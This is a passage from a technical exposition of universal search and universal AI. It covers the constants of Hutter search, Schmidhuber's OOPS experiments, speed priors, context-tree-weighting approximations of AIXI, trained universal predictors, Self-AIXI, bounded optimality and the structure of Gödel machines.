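One of these two limits always applies, so their sum, 5 · t_p(x) + 4 · T_B, covers both cases. Inserting T_B gives the constants:

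```
d_p = 40 · 2^(l(p)+l(t_p))
c_p = 40 · 2^(L+1) · O(L²)
```

The factor of 5 depends on how the processes share the time. If C gets 98% and the others 1% each, the factor falls to 4/0.98, or about 4.08, but the 40 in both constants rises to 400. Changing the shares can bring the factor down to 4 + ε for any small positive ε, with constants that grow in proportion to 1/ε, but it cannot bring the factor below 4. Schmidhuber reports in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* that Hutter told him in 2002 that a factor of 1 + ε was possible.

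The constant d_p still contains an exponential factor, but it multiplies only the time needed to compute the bound. Computing a bound such as 2n³ takes very few steps. Some programs have a correctness proof but no time bound that is both good and quick to compute. Hutter mentions programs for the travelling salesman problem as an example. The only bound available may then be the program's actual running time, which a computer finds by running the program and counting its steps. This makes time_tp(x) as large as the running time itself, so the total factor becomes 5 + d_p, and the exponential factor multiplies the running time again, as it does in Levin search.

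### What the additive constant amounts to

Hutter illustrates the theorem with the multiplication of two n × n matrices. The standard method takes n²(2n − 1) steps, so 2n³ is a valid time bound. In 1969, Volker Strassen published a method that takes about c · n^2.81 steps, where c is a constant. Given only the standard method, Hutter search would take at most 5c · n^2.81 steps, plus c_p and a small term for computing the bound. Nobody knows whether there is also a method that provably takes d · n² · log n steps, but if there is, Hutter search already runs in 5d · n² · log n steps plus constants.

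Levin search cannot do this, because the fastest check Hutter knew of for a matrix product took about as long as Strassen's method. Hutter also notes that people did not use Strassen's method, because the constant c was so large that the standard method was faster for every matrix size that came up in practice. He concedes that his own constants are far larger.

Suppose the proof has 1,000 bits and the constant hidden in O(L²) is 1. Then

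```
c_p = 40 · 2^1001 · 1,000² ≈ 9 × 10^308
```

or about 10^309 steps. This is about 80 times the set-up time of AIXItl for proofs of the same length. The standard method would take this long only for matrices with nearly 10^103 rows, whereas the observable universe has about 10^80 atoms. And 1,000 bits is probably far too short, since the proof has to contain both the program and its time bound.

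Schmidhuber writes that "constants beyond 2^500 do not even make sense within this universe", and that one may view both Levin search and Hutter search as academic exercises. Under the same assumption about O(L²), c_p reaches 2^500 when the proof is about 476 bits (60 characters) long.

Hutter suggests several ways to reduce the computation time. Process A does not depend on the input, so it can resume where it stopped, and a user who evaluates the same function many times incurs c_p only once. A better theorem prover could also find proofs without checking every string. Hutter search cannot replace its own proof search, but a Gödel machine, which also starts with universal search over proofs, can rewrite its own.

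More speculatively, Hutter suggests using "holographic" proofs, which a computer can check exponentially faster in some circumstances. He expects this to reduce c_p and d_p to their logarithms. It is hard to see how, because faster checking would reduce only the L² factor in c_p. The factor 2^(L+1) counts the strings that process A has to try, and it would remain even if each check took a single step.

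Chedid claims that his variant avoids the large additive constant. It searches through proofs with a doubling budget, much as Levin search does with programs, and he derives a running time of O(L²) · t_p(x). But he assumes that the search stops before its budget exceeds t_p(x), and the variant does not reach proofs of L bits until its budget is 2^L. With a 1,000-bit proof, the bound therefore applies only to inputs on which the program itself may run for 2^1000 steps or more. On smaller inputs, the search still takes about 2^1000 steps to find the program.

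### Problems with no fastest program

Hutter's theorem seems to conflict with Manuel Blum's 1967 speed-up theorem, under which some functions have no fastest program, even approximately. For any computable amount of speed-up, such as from t steps to log t steps, there is a function for which every program can be improved by that much on all but finitely many inputs. The improved program can be improved in the same way, and so on forever. The programs in this sequence get longer and longer, and no procedure can generate the sequence.

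Hutter search avoids contradicting Blum's speed-up theorem because it considers only programs with proofs of correctness and of a time bound. When it is applied to one of Blum's functions, Hutter search is itself a program that computes the function, so some other program must be far faster on almost all inputs. Hutter's theorem implies that the formal system cannot prove both that this faster program is correct and that it has a quickly computable time bound low enough to show the improvement. Process A therefore never adds the program to the list with such a bound.

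Hutter says this restriction matters little for well-specified problems, because people who invent algorithms for them usually prove that the algorithms work and often prove good time bounds too. The theorem does not help with poorly specified problems.

Hutter also proved that the fastest program for a function is among the shortest, although Blum's theorem might suggest that ever faster programs have to be ever longer. We can take the shortest program that provably computes the function and use it as the starting point p\* for Hutter search. The combination is only a fixed number of bits longer than that program, and it satisfies the same kind of time bound. A longer program whose time bound is provable and quick to compute can be faster only by a constant factor or a fixed number of steps.

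The formal system that Hutter search uses cannot prove that Hutter search is correct, as Peter van Emde Boas pointed out to Hutter. If the system were inconsistent, it could prove that a wrong program was right, and process C might run that program. A proof within the system that Hutter search always gives the right answer would therefore prove that the system is consistent, and a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. We can still argue from outside the system that Hutter search is correct.

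### The programming language and the constant

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, and this matters far more for Levin search than for prediction. Running programs through a 100-bit interpreter adds about 69 to a predictor's error bound but can slow a search by a factor of 2^100.

Schmidhuber generalises the time shares of Levin search by letting the user choose the probability P(p) of each program p. This distribution is the searcher's bias. A searcher is bias-optimal if, for any total time T, it solves every problem that has a solution p satisfying

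```
time to create and test p ≤ P(p) · T
```

A searcher is n-bias-optimal if, within total time T, it solves any problem that has a solution program p taking at most P(p) · T/n to create and test, where P(p) is the probability the searcher initially assigns to p. It is bias-optimal if n = 1. If a solution program has probability 1/1,000 and takes a million steps to create and test, a bias-optimal searcher solves the problem within a billion steps, and an 8-bias-optimal searcher within eight billion. Levin search corresponds to P(p) = 2^(−l(p)), where l(p) is the length of p in bits, and is bias-optimal up to a small factor.

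The definition also applies to small sets of candidates. Schmidhuber gives the example of a planner that can search either depth-first or breadth-first. Breadth-first search needs more storage, and moving data from memory to disk can slow it down by a factor of 10,000 or more. If we do not know which method will be faster, we can give each half the time, and the search will take at most twice as long as the faster method alone.

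The user can put knowledge into the language by making useful instructions more probable. In many programming languages, an opening bracket always follows the word "while", so its probability after "while" can be 1, and including it doesn't lower the program's probability. A long program can still have a high probability if most of its instructions are easy to predict from the earlier ones.

Levin doubts that the constants have to be enormous. He argues that human brains evolved for jumping in trees, yet people prove Fermat's theorem, so they must have some efficient and fairly universal method of guessing. He says that a searcher would need a very "pure" language that wastes almost no bits, and he suspects that the brain has one, but he calls this just a feeling. He asks formally whether every algorithm for colouring graphs with three colours can be made ten times faster on some infinite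 set of graphs, and this question remains open. Human success suggests that good starting languages exist, but we can't infer from it how long a machine would take to find one, because people have inherited the results of evolution and of centuries of mathematics.

The same principle applies when the candidates are sequences of actions instead of programs. *From Levin's Universal Search to Policy-Guided Tree Search* (Li, 2026) describes Levin tree search, in which a learned policy assigns a probability to every move. The search examines at most as many positions as the length of a solution divided by the probability the policy gives it. For a 20-move solution, that is about 21 million positions if the policy gives each correct move a probability of 0.5, but only about 164 if the probability is 0.9. Li reports that one version learned to solve Rubik's Cube after examining a few hundred positions.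 These searches are less general than a search over arbitrary programs, because they only look for a path to a goal in a deterministic puzzle.

### Reusing earlier solutions

Neither Levin search nor Hutter search uses the solution of one problem to find the solution of the next more quickly. Solomonoff proposed in the 1980s that a machine should build new programs out of references to its earlier solutions. A machine that has stored 1,024 solutions can refer to any of them with 10 bits. If a solution is 500 bits long, referring to it instead of writing it out would shorten a new program by 490 bits and reduce the search time by a factor of up to 2^490.

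Achille and Soatto (2026) give a general form of this relationship in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*. The base-2 logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up equals the number of bits of information that past data share with the solution. Ten shared bits therefore allow a speed-up of about a thousand times, and data unrelated to the solution allow none. If a k-bit program could describe the process that generated both the data and the task, past data can speed up the search by at most a factor of 2^k.

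Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS), from 2002, applies this idea to a sequence of tasks. After solving a task, it freezes the successful program so that later programs can call it, or copy and edit it, but cannot change the original. For the next task, OOPS spends half its time on extensions of the most recent successful program and half on new programs, which have to solve all the tasks so far. New programs can also change the probabilities of the instructions that follow, which amounts to changing the search procedure.

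OOPS is 8-bias-optimal, apart from hardware costs. It may lose a factor of 2 by dividing its time between extensions and new programs, another by doubling its time limit, and another by undoing the changes each failed program made to memory. With hardware costs included, Schmidhuber expected OOPS to be less than about 100 times slower than a bias-optimal searcher with the same bias and the same frozen programs. Because both searchers have the same bias, OOPS will still take too long if every suitable program has a tiny probability.

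Schmidhuber tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is more than a billion for 30 disks, but a short recursive program can generate it for any n. The program moves the top n − 1 disks to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the target peg, and moves the rest on top of it.

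OOPS searched for programs in a language of 73 instructions, on a personal computer that performed one to two million steps a second. It could not solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle for more than three disks within a week. Schmidhuber then trained it on 30 easier tasks. In the n-th task, the program had to write n ones followed by n twos, and the same program had to work for all smaller n. The 30 Hanoi tasks came next, and again one program had to solve every size so far.

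| Result | Total time, roughly |
|---|---|
| General program for the ones and twos | 0.3 days |
| Program for one and two disks | more than 1 day |
| General program for the Towers of Hanoi | 3 days |
| All 60 tasks finished | 4 days |

OOPS solved the first five ones-and-twos tasks by adding instructions to a clumsy program. On the sixth, it found a recursive program with five instructions, which solved all the remaining tasks. The final Hanoi program had ten instructions and did not call the recursive program. Its first three instructions raised the probabilities of that program's instructions, which made recursion more likely, and the other seven built the solution.

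Schmidhuber calculated that the ten-instruction program had a probability of 9.3 × 10^(−11). Without the earlier solution, the seven essential instructions would have had a probability of 4.5 × 10^(−14), about 2,000 times lower. Schmidhuber describes the gain as a factor of "1000 or so", the difference between a few days and several years. In Achille and Soatto's terms, the easier tasks supplied about ten or eleven useful bits.

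Schmidhuber calculated the factor of 1,000 from one run rather than waiting several years for an untrained search to finish. He had also helped the system considerably by giving its language instructions for moving a disk and swapping the roles of pegs, making some useful instructions more probable, and choosing the training tasks. OOPS does not invent easier tasks for itself, and a badly chosen sequence of tasks can take longer to solve than the final task alone. OOPS must also be able to undo the effects of failed programs, which is possible in a simulation but may not be with a physical robot.

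The choice of language had an even larger effect than the training. Schmidhuber noted that if he had kept only the seven instructions used in the essential part of the Hanoi program, and made them equally likely, that part would have had a probability of 1.2 × 10^(−6), about 13,000 times the probability OOPS achieved after its training. He estimated that OOPS could then have solved the ten-disk puzzle in less than an hour without first training on easier tasks. But he could only choose those seven instructions because he already knew the solution, and the resulting language would no longer be universal.

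Schmidhuber also estimated what such a method could find with the best hardware that physics allows. A computer with the mass of the sun might take a minute to find a new 200-bit program that runs for 10^20 steps. For a 300-bit program, the same computer would need 2^100 times as long, or about 2 × 10^24 years. These limits apply to the bits the machine still has to find, so it could find a much longer program if most of that program came from earlier solutions.

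## How practical agents avoid the cost, and what they give up

Levin search and Hutter search keep every program as a candidate, so neither removes the exponential factor. An agent that has to act within seconds must give something up. Designers have made universal agents faster by penalising slow programs, considering only simple models, sampling possible futures instead of listing them all, and doing most of the computation during training.

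### Penalising slow programs

Solomonoff's prior does not depend on running time, so a short program keeps its full weight even if it needs a trillion years to print the data. Schmidhuber's Speed Prior (2002) gives low probability to data that take long to compute. He based it on the version of Levin search that doubles its time budget at each restart. Each restart has half the weight of the one before, so a program that first prints the data at a late restart contributes little.

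Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, rewrote the Speed Prior in a simpler form, which is correct up to a constant factor, and proposed a variant based on Levin's Kt:

```
Speed Prior:   S_Fast(x) ≈ Σ 2^(−2ℓ(p)) / t(p,x)
Variant:       S_Kt(x)   = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)) / t(p,x)
```

Both sums are over the programs p that print the data x, and t(p,x) is the number of steps p takes to do so. Suppose a 10-bit program prints the data in a million steps and a 15-bit program prints them in a thousand. Solomonoff's prior gives the shorter program 32 times the weight of the faster one, whereas S_Kt gives the faster one about 31 times the weight of the shorter. The Speed Prior gives them roughly equal weight because it counts length twice.

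Filan and colleagues proved how well both priors predict and how long they take to compute. A program runs in polynomial time if it takes fewer steps than a fixed power of the data's length n, such as n³.

| | Speed Prior | S_Kt |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on a sequence that some program computes in polynomial time | O(log n) | O(log n) |
| Extra errors on random data with probabilities that are quick to estimate | no useful bound known | O(√(n log n)) |
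| Time to compute for any data | exponential in n | doubly exponential in n |
| Time to compute for a sequence that some program computes in polynomial time | polynomial | exponential |

For the Speed Prior, the O-notation in the last row hides a large constant. If an ℓ-bit program prints the first n bits in f(n) steps, the method takes up to about 2^(2ℓ) · f(n)/ε steps to calculate their probability to within a relative error of ε, ignoring a logarithmic factor. For a 100-bit program, 2^(2ℓ) is about 10^60. The Speed Prior makes the calculation finite, but the number of steps still grows exponentially with the length of the program.

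No algorithm could compute either prior in polynomial time for all data. If one could, we could use it to generate a sequence by always choosing the bit it predicts with lower probability. This sequence would take only polynomial time to compute, so the predictor should make O(log n) errors on it, but it would get every bit wrong. A predictor that learns every sequence in a class of this kind must therefore lie outside that class.

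Filan and colleagues compare the speed priors with a method Vladimir Vovk published in 1989, which does run in polynomial time. The user has to choose a time limit in advance, and the method learns only environments within that limit.

### Mixing only simple models

Context tree weighting, a method from data compression, uses only models in which the next bit depends on at most the D most recent bits. Veness, Ng and colleagues built what they describe as the first computationally feasible approximation to AIXI with this method in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009).

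Each model is a tree that determines which recent bits are used to predict the next one. One tree might use only the last bit, while another might also use the one before it if the last bit is 0. Each branch ends in a leaf, which counts the zeros and ones that have followed that branch's bits. After a zeros and b ones, the leaf predicts a 1 with probability (b + 1/2)/(a + b + 1). This probability starts at 1/2 and moves towards the observed frequency of ones.

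Take D = 2 and the data 0 1 0 1 0 1. The first two bits serve as the starting context, which leaves 0, 1, 0, 1 to predict. There are five possible trees:

| Bits the tree uses | Prior weight | Probability of 0, 1, 0, 1 | Weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 3/128 | 1/7 |
| The last bit | 1/8 | 9/64 | 3/14 |
| The last bit, and the one before if the last is 0 | 1/8 | 9/64 | 3/14 |
| The last bit, and the one before if the last is 1 | 1/8 | 9/64 | 3/14 |
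| Both bits | 1/8 | 9/64 | 3/14 |

The prior gives more weight to trees with short descriptions, as Solomonoff's prior does to short programs. The first tree's counts are two zeros and two ones, so it predicts a 0 next with probability 1/2. In the other four trees, a 0 has followed a 1 both times, so they predict a 0 with probability 5/6. The mixture's probability of a 0 is therefore 1/7 × 1/2 + 6/7 × 5/6 = 11/14, or about 0.79.

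Context tree weighting gets the same answer without listing the trees. It stores one full tree of depth D, with counts at every node, and calculates a value P for each node from the bottom up:

```
at depth D:   P(node) = KT(node)
elsewhere:    P(node) = ½ · KT(node) + ½ · P(child 0) · P(child 1)
```

KT(node) is the probability that the counting rule gives to all the bits that have followed the node's context. The first term of the sum covers trees that stop at this node, and the second covers trees that continue. In the example, two zeros followed a 1, so KT = 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8. The node for "last bit 1" has one child with the same data and one with none, so its value is ½ · 3/8 + ½ · 3/8 · 1 = 3/8. By symmetry, the value of the node for "last bit 0" is also 3/8. At the top of the tree, P = ½ · 3/128 + ½ · 3/8 · 3/8 = 21/256, which equals the weighted sum over the five trees in the table.

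The number of trees rises from 5 at depth 2 to 26 at depth 3, 677 at depth 4 and about 10^181 at depth 10. For each new bit, context tree weighting updates only the nodes on a single path, which number D + 1 at depth D, or 11 at depth 10. Veness and colleagues give the running time as O(2^(2^D)) for a direct calculation and O(D) for context tree weighting. They used depths of up to 96, for which the number of trees has more than 10^28 digits.

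This shortcut works because each tree splits into two independent halves. Bits that followed a 0 affect only one half, bits that followed a 1 affect only the other, and each half can take any shape regardless of the other's. The single product P(child 0) · P(child 1) therefore covers every combination.

Arbitrary programs do not split into independent parts that one multiplication can combine. Two programs that differ in one bit may behave completely differently, and a program can make each output bit depend on the whole history.

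Context tree weighting and a mixture over programs also differ on the adversarial sequence. A program that generates such a sequence against context tree weighting has to keep counts over the whole history. No tree of limited depth can reproduce that sequence, so context tree weighting can fail on it without breaking any guarantee. A mixture over programs has to learn the sequence if the program that generates it is within the limits on length and time. Such a mixture therefore cannot be as fast as all the programs it covers, although this argument does not prove that it must take 2^l times as long.

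Veness and colleagues used one context tree for each bit of the percept and included the agent's actions in the context. The time per cycle grows with the depth of the trees and the number of percept bits, but not with how long the agent has been running. The guarantee covers only environments with fixed rules in which the next percept depends on a limited number of recent cycles. In the largest test, a version of Pacman, each cycle takes up 26 bits, so a 96-bit context covers fewer than four cycles, and the agent cannot use the position of a ghost it last saw five cycles ago. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound.

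### Sampling futures

Cheap predictions still leave the planning tree. In the Pacman test, the agent has 4 actions and 2^16 possible observations, so there are 2^72 (about 5 × 10^21) futures of four cycles, even ignoring rewards. Veness and colleagues used 500 simulated futures per action instead. Their planner, ρUCT, extends a search method that had worked well in computer Go. Each simulation has four steps:

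1. Follow the search tree from the present, choosing actions by a score and drawing each percept at random from the context-tree model.
2. On reaching a history that is not yet in the tree, add it as a new node.
3. From there, choose random actions until the planning horizon.
4. Update the average reward of every node along the path.

The score of an action a after a history h is

```
average reward (scaled to lie between 0 and 1) + C · √( ln T(h) / T(ha) )
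```

T(h) is the number of simulations that have passed through h, T(ha) is the number that then took action a, and C sets how much the planner explores. Suppose that after 100 simulations, one action averages 0.6 over 90 tries and another averages 0.5 over 10. With C = 1, their scores are 0.83 and 1.18, so the next simulation takes the second action. As the number of simulations grows, the averages converge to the values that full planning would give under the same model. The agent can stop at any time and take the best action so far.

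Veness and colleagues first let the agent learn a model while exploring, then measured its average reward over 5,000 cycles without exploration. They list the resources it needed to come close to optimal play, on a workstation with two four-core processors:

| Task | Cycles of experience | Simulations per action | Seconds per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with four cells in a row | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 |
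| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 |
| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 |
| Kuhn poker (three cards) | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 |

In the tiger task, the agent gets a reward of 10 for opening the door that hides gold and −100 for opening the door that hides a tiger. Listening gives a reward of −1 and identifies the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time. In the extended version, the agent can only hear the tiger while sitting but has to stand up before it opens a door, so it needs to plan several steps ahead.

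The agent matched or beat two earlier general learners, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on every task where Veness and colleagues compared them. They also replaced ρUCT with a simpler planner that averages random simulations without building a tree. With this planner, the average reward fell from 3.97 to −0.97 in the extended tiger task and from 0.25 to 0.20 in rock-paper-scissors, but changed by at most 0.03 in the other six tasks. Veness and colleagues suggest that an accurate model mattered more than planning in most of these small tasks.

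Pacman has about 10^60 underlying states, and nobody knows the best strategy for the version the agent played. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, and it improved with both experience and search. It did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill.

Reducing computation this way makes the agent need more data. A short program can describe a maze with four cells, so a universal predictor should learn the maze from far fewer than 5,000 cycles. Context trees have to learn separate frequencies for each context, even when one simple rule explains them all.

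The agent also loses AIXI's built-in exploration. AIXI tries an uncertain action when it expects the information to bring more reward later, but this agent looks only 2 to 12 cycles ahead and misses any benefit beyond that. Veness and colleagues therefore made it take random actions, often at first and less often later.

### Training a network on random programs

*Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) moves most of the computation into training. Solomonoff's prior can't be computed, but it is easy to sample by feeding random bits to a universal machine and recording what it prints. This requires running one program at a time instead of all of them. A network then learns to predict these outputs symbol by symbol. The predictor with the lowest average log loss (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct symbol) is the weighted mixture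 of all the programs. A large enough network with unlimited data and perfect training would therefore reproduce the mixture and need only one pass per prediction.

Grau-Moya and colleagues wrote a small programming language with seven instructions. They ran random programs for at most 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells, and kept up to 256 symbols of output. Training took 500,000 rounds of 128 sequences, or 64 million sequences. The networks included Transformers, the type used in today's language models, and LSTMs, an older type that reads a sequence one symbol at a time.

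They could not compare the networks with the exact universal predictor, because nobody can compute it. In a separate experiment, they trained networks on random context trees, for which context tree weighting is the best possible predictor. The largest Transformer matched it and the largest LSTM came close. On the random programs, larger networks predicted better, and every network beat a loose bound calculated from the programs that generated the data. Transformers trained on random programs also improved slightly on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, that they had not trained on.

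However, when Grau-Moya and colleagues extended the context-tree data from 256 to 1,024 symbols, the Transformers failed and the LSTMs performed best. A universal predictor would have no such limit, and the researchers say they cannot guarantee that their networks are universal.

The exponential factor also affects the training data. If coin flips determine each program, a particular 26-bit program comes up about once in 64 million samples, and a particular 100-bit program practically never. The network therefore has to handle almost all longer programs by generalising from others it has seen. Designers can make interesting programs more likely, and Grau-Moya and colleagues proved that the prior remains universal after this change under mild conditions. In their programming language, the change raised the share of interesting programs by a factor of 137.

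### How small training errors can matter

A real network only approximates the mixture. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculated how much this matters. Let η be the network's total excess log loss in bits, averaged over sequences drawn from the mixture, and let w be the prior weight of the true environment. Then the sum of the network's squared prediction errors is at most

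```
1.1 · ( log₂(1/w) + η/w )
```

The first term is similar to the bound for a perfect universal predictor, and the second accounts for the error added by approximation. With η = 0.01, the bound is about 22 for an environment of weight 2^(−10), but about 12 million for one of weight 2^(−30). Li and Teng proved that errors this large, up to a constant factor, can occur in infinitely many environments.

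Their construction shows how a small average loss can hide a large failure. Suppose an opening has a probability of one in a million under the mixture. If a network predicted the 10,000 bits after that opening no better than a coin flip, its average loss would rise by at most 10,000/1,000,000 = 0.01 bits. But in an environment that always starts with that opening, the network would be guessing at all 10,000 bits.

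The extra error is much smaller on average. It is only O(η) if environments come up with the same probabilities as in training, and O(log C + Cη) if some are up to C times as likely in use as in training. Li and Teng take this as a reason to add training data for tasks that are rare but important. So a network can avoid the exponential running time and still predict well on average, but it risks errors on a particular environment that grow exponentially with that environment's complexity.

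No computable predictor can keep η finite forever. A program can run the predictor and always print the symbol with the lower predicted probability. The predictor's error on this adversarial sequence grows without limit, but by Li and Teng's bound, a finite η would keep the error finite. The bound can therefore apply to a real network only for sequences of limited length, or relative to a narrower mixture.

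Researchers disagree about whether language models trained on human text approximate universal induction. Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that the models' ability to learn new tasks from a few examples may be a sign of a rough approximation. *Large language models as computable approximations to Solomonoff induction* (Wan and Mei, 2025) takes that view in its title, while *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) rejects it. Li and Teng's results suggest that good average scores cannot settle the question, because a predictor can do well on average and still fail badly in rare environments.

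### Predicting one's own actions

Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI in 2023 to avoid planning over all sequences of future actions. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes how the agent predicts its own future behaviour instead. It keeps two mixtures, one over possible environments and one over policies it might be following. For each available action, it estimates the total reward of taking that action now and then behaving as the policy mixture predicts. It takes the action with the highest estimate, then updates both mixtures.

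The earlier example with two environments shows how Self-AIXI differs from AIXI. Going left gives a reward of 1 and going right an expected 0.8, but AIXI values right at 2.4 and left at 2, because it assumes that it will make the best use of what going right reveals. If Self-AIXI starts with no knowledge of its own behaviour and predicts a random second action, it values right at 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7 and left at 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, so it goes left. If it had learned to expect itself to choose the best second action, it would value right at 2.4, as AIXI does.

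Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI eventually acts as well as AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains that this requires the mixture to include the agent's own policy, which is difficult to arrange because the policy depends on the mixture. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) addresses the problem with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it.

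*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) raises another objection, credited to Wyeth (2025), that the proof by Catt and colleagues relies on unjustified assumptions. The paper repairs the result by having the agent take a random action with a small fixed probability. The agent then provably comes within a small margin of optimal behaviour in the long run, but it never stops taking random actions.

Self-AIXI reduces the computation needed for planning, but not the computation needed to consider every environment. If its mixtures cover all programs, it is no more computable than AIXI. Veness and colleagues had already tried self-prediction on a small scale. They trained a context-tree model to predict their planner's choices. Using those predictions instead of random actions in the simulations improved performance in the cheese maze.

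### Bounded optimality

All these methods start from an ideal that ignores computation and then cut it down. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, started from the machine. A program is bounded optimal if no other program that the same machine can run performs better in the given environments:

```
bounded-optimal program = arg max V(p, M, E), over all programs p that machine M can run
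```

V(p, M, E) is the expected performance of program p on machine M in the environments E. It depends partly on how long p takes to decide, because the environment changes in the meantime and a good move may be worth nothing after the deadline.

Asymptotic optimality can give the opposite ranking. If we must choose among methods A and B from the first section and the method that needs n³ steps, with an input of size 1,000 and a one-second deadline, the n³ method is the best, although it is the worst in O-notation. Similarly, on a machine just fast enough for the programs that AIXItl runs, AIXItl itself would miss every deadline.

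Russell and Subramanian claimed that bounded optimality is desirable in practice, that people can build programs that provably have it, and that artificial intelligence can usefully be seen as the study of bounded optimality. They considered the first claim uncontroversial and were less sure of the third.

Finding the best program is hard because even a machine with one kilobyte of memory can hold 2^8192 different programs. Russell and Subramanian made the problem manageable by restricting the agent's architecture to a class for which the best configuration can be found efficiently. That configuration is the best only within that class and for the chosen machine and environments, so a faster processor or a new task may call for a different program.

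They also defined a weaker property, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program has it if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it does at least as well in all sufficiently hard cases as the best program does on the original machine. This property is easier to achieve and less sensitive to hardware details, but like O-notation it puts no limit on the constant.

### AIXI as a standard and as a guide

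Hutter and others see AIXI as the standard that practical agents should approach. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) compares it to minimax, the rule for perfect play in games like chess. Chess programs cannot search to the end of the game, but their designers can use minimax as the target to approximate. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, Schmidhuber considers the universal approach infeasible in practice but calls it a yardstick for any future approach to general AI. Genewein and colleagues write that some algorithms approximate AIXI from below and provably improve with more computation.

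Critics question whether a computable agent can keep any of this ideal's advantages. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) reports Tom Sterkenburg's 2018 conclusion that no computable approximation can have any of the optimality properties of Solomonoff induction. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) traces the conflict between universality and computability to Hilary Putnam's criticism of Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. It also cites the "no free lunch" principle from machine learning, which holds that a method learns well only where its assumptions suit the situation. On this view, designers gain more from choosing good assumptions than from trying to consider every program.

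The agent built by Veness and colleagues offers some support for each side. They present AIXI as a principle that can guide the design of practical algorithms, and their agent follows its structure, with a mixture of models weighted by simplicity and a planner that looks ahead using that mixture. But the methods that made the agent practical to run were context tree weighting, which came from data compression, and a planner that came from research on search in games. What the agent could learn depended on which models were left out, and AIXI's definition does not specify how to choose them.

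The comparison with minimax is also weak because a computer can calculate the exact minimax value of a small enough game and measure how far a program falls short of it, but nobody can do this for AIXI's expected reward under the universal prior. Veness and colleagues could tell that their agent was close to optimal in Kuhn poker because the game has been solved, and the second player is known to earn at most 1/18 of a chip per round against a perfect opponent. They had no such figure for Pacman and could only report that the agent kept improving.

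## How a Gödel machine decides to rewrite itself

AIXItl and Hutter search never change the way they look for proofs. A Gödel machine starts with a similar search, but the search is part of the software it can replace. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) requires that before the machine replaces any code, whether a single subroutine or the entire program, it must prove that switching to the new code has higher utility than continuing with the old.

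### The machine and its storage

The machine runs in cycles, numbered from 1 to the end of its life at T, which it may or may not know in advance. Its memory, including all programs and data, is one string of bits, s. In each cycle the hardware performs one elementary operation, which turns the old string into the new one by a fixed rule F:

```
s(t) = F( s(t−1), Env(t−1) )
```

Env is the state of the environment. Schmidhuber (2009), in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, divides the string into parts according to what can write to them. The main parts are:

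| Part | Contents | What writes to it |
|---|---|---|
| time | Number of the current cycle | Hardware only |
| x | Inputs from the environment | Hardware, when a program requests an input |
| y | Outputs to the environment | The problem solver |
| p | All the software, including the axioms | switchprog |
| Notes | Working storage for the current proof technique | Proof techniques |
| proof | The lines proved so far | Proof techniques, through special instructions |
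| switchprog | A program that would carry out the proposed rewrite | Proof techniques, through a special instruction |
| switchbit | 0 for "continue", 1 for "switch" | A checking routine |

Once switchprog runs, it can change everything except the clock, the inputs and other parts reserved for the hardware.

The software p starts with two programs that run side by side. The problem solver, e(1), interacts with the environment and can be any existing method, including AIXItl. The proof searcher looks for useful rewrites. In *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group who was building a Gödel machine, called the two programs Solver and Searcher and added a Scheduler that divides the computer's time between them. The Searcher can rewrite all three. One of the simplest rewrites would only change how much time each program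 gets.

### Utility and computing time

The user supplies a utility function u. Schmidhuber's standard example is the expected sum of all rewards from now until the end of the machine's life:

```
u(s, Env) = E_μ[ r(time) + r(time+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]
```

Here r(τ) is the reward in cycle τ, and E_μ is the expected value under a probability distribution μ over the environment's reactions. The distribution μ may be unknown, except that it belongs to some set M.

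In AIXI's formula, a cycle is one action and one percept, and the computation between them takes no time. In a Gödel machine, a cycle is one operation of the hardware, so every step of computation, including the proof search, uses up part of the machine's life. Schmidhuber gives the example of a machine that has 100 years to live and considers using 10 of them to build faster hardware. If it receives no reward during those 10 years, building the hardware increases its total reward only if the yearly reward then rises by more than a ninth. In O-notation, the 10 years would disappear as an additive constant.

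The user can choose other functions, such as the worst-case reward. To get a theorem proved quickly, the user can set the reward to 1/t for a proof that takes t steps. Halving the number of steps doubles the reward, so constant factors matter.

### The six groups of axioms

The proof searcher can only reason about things its axioms describe. Schmidhuber divides the axioms into six groups:

| Group | What the axioms describe | Example |
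|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How each operation changes the storage | The pointer to the next instruction goes up by 1 unless the program jumps elsewhere |
| Reward | The value of inputs, and the cost of computation and actions | Total reward rises by 3 when two particular input bits are both 1 |
| Environment | Which inputs can follow which outputs | The environment follows some computable probability distribution |
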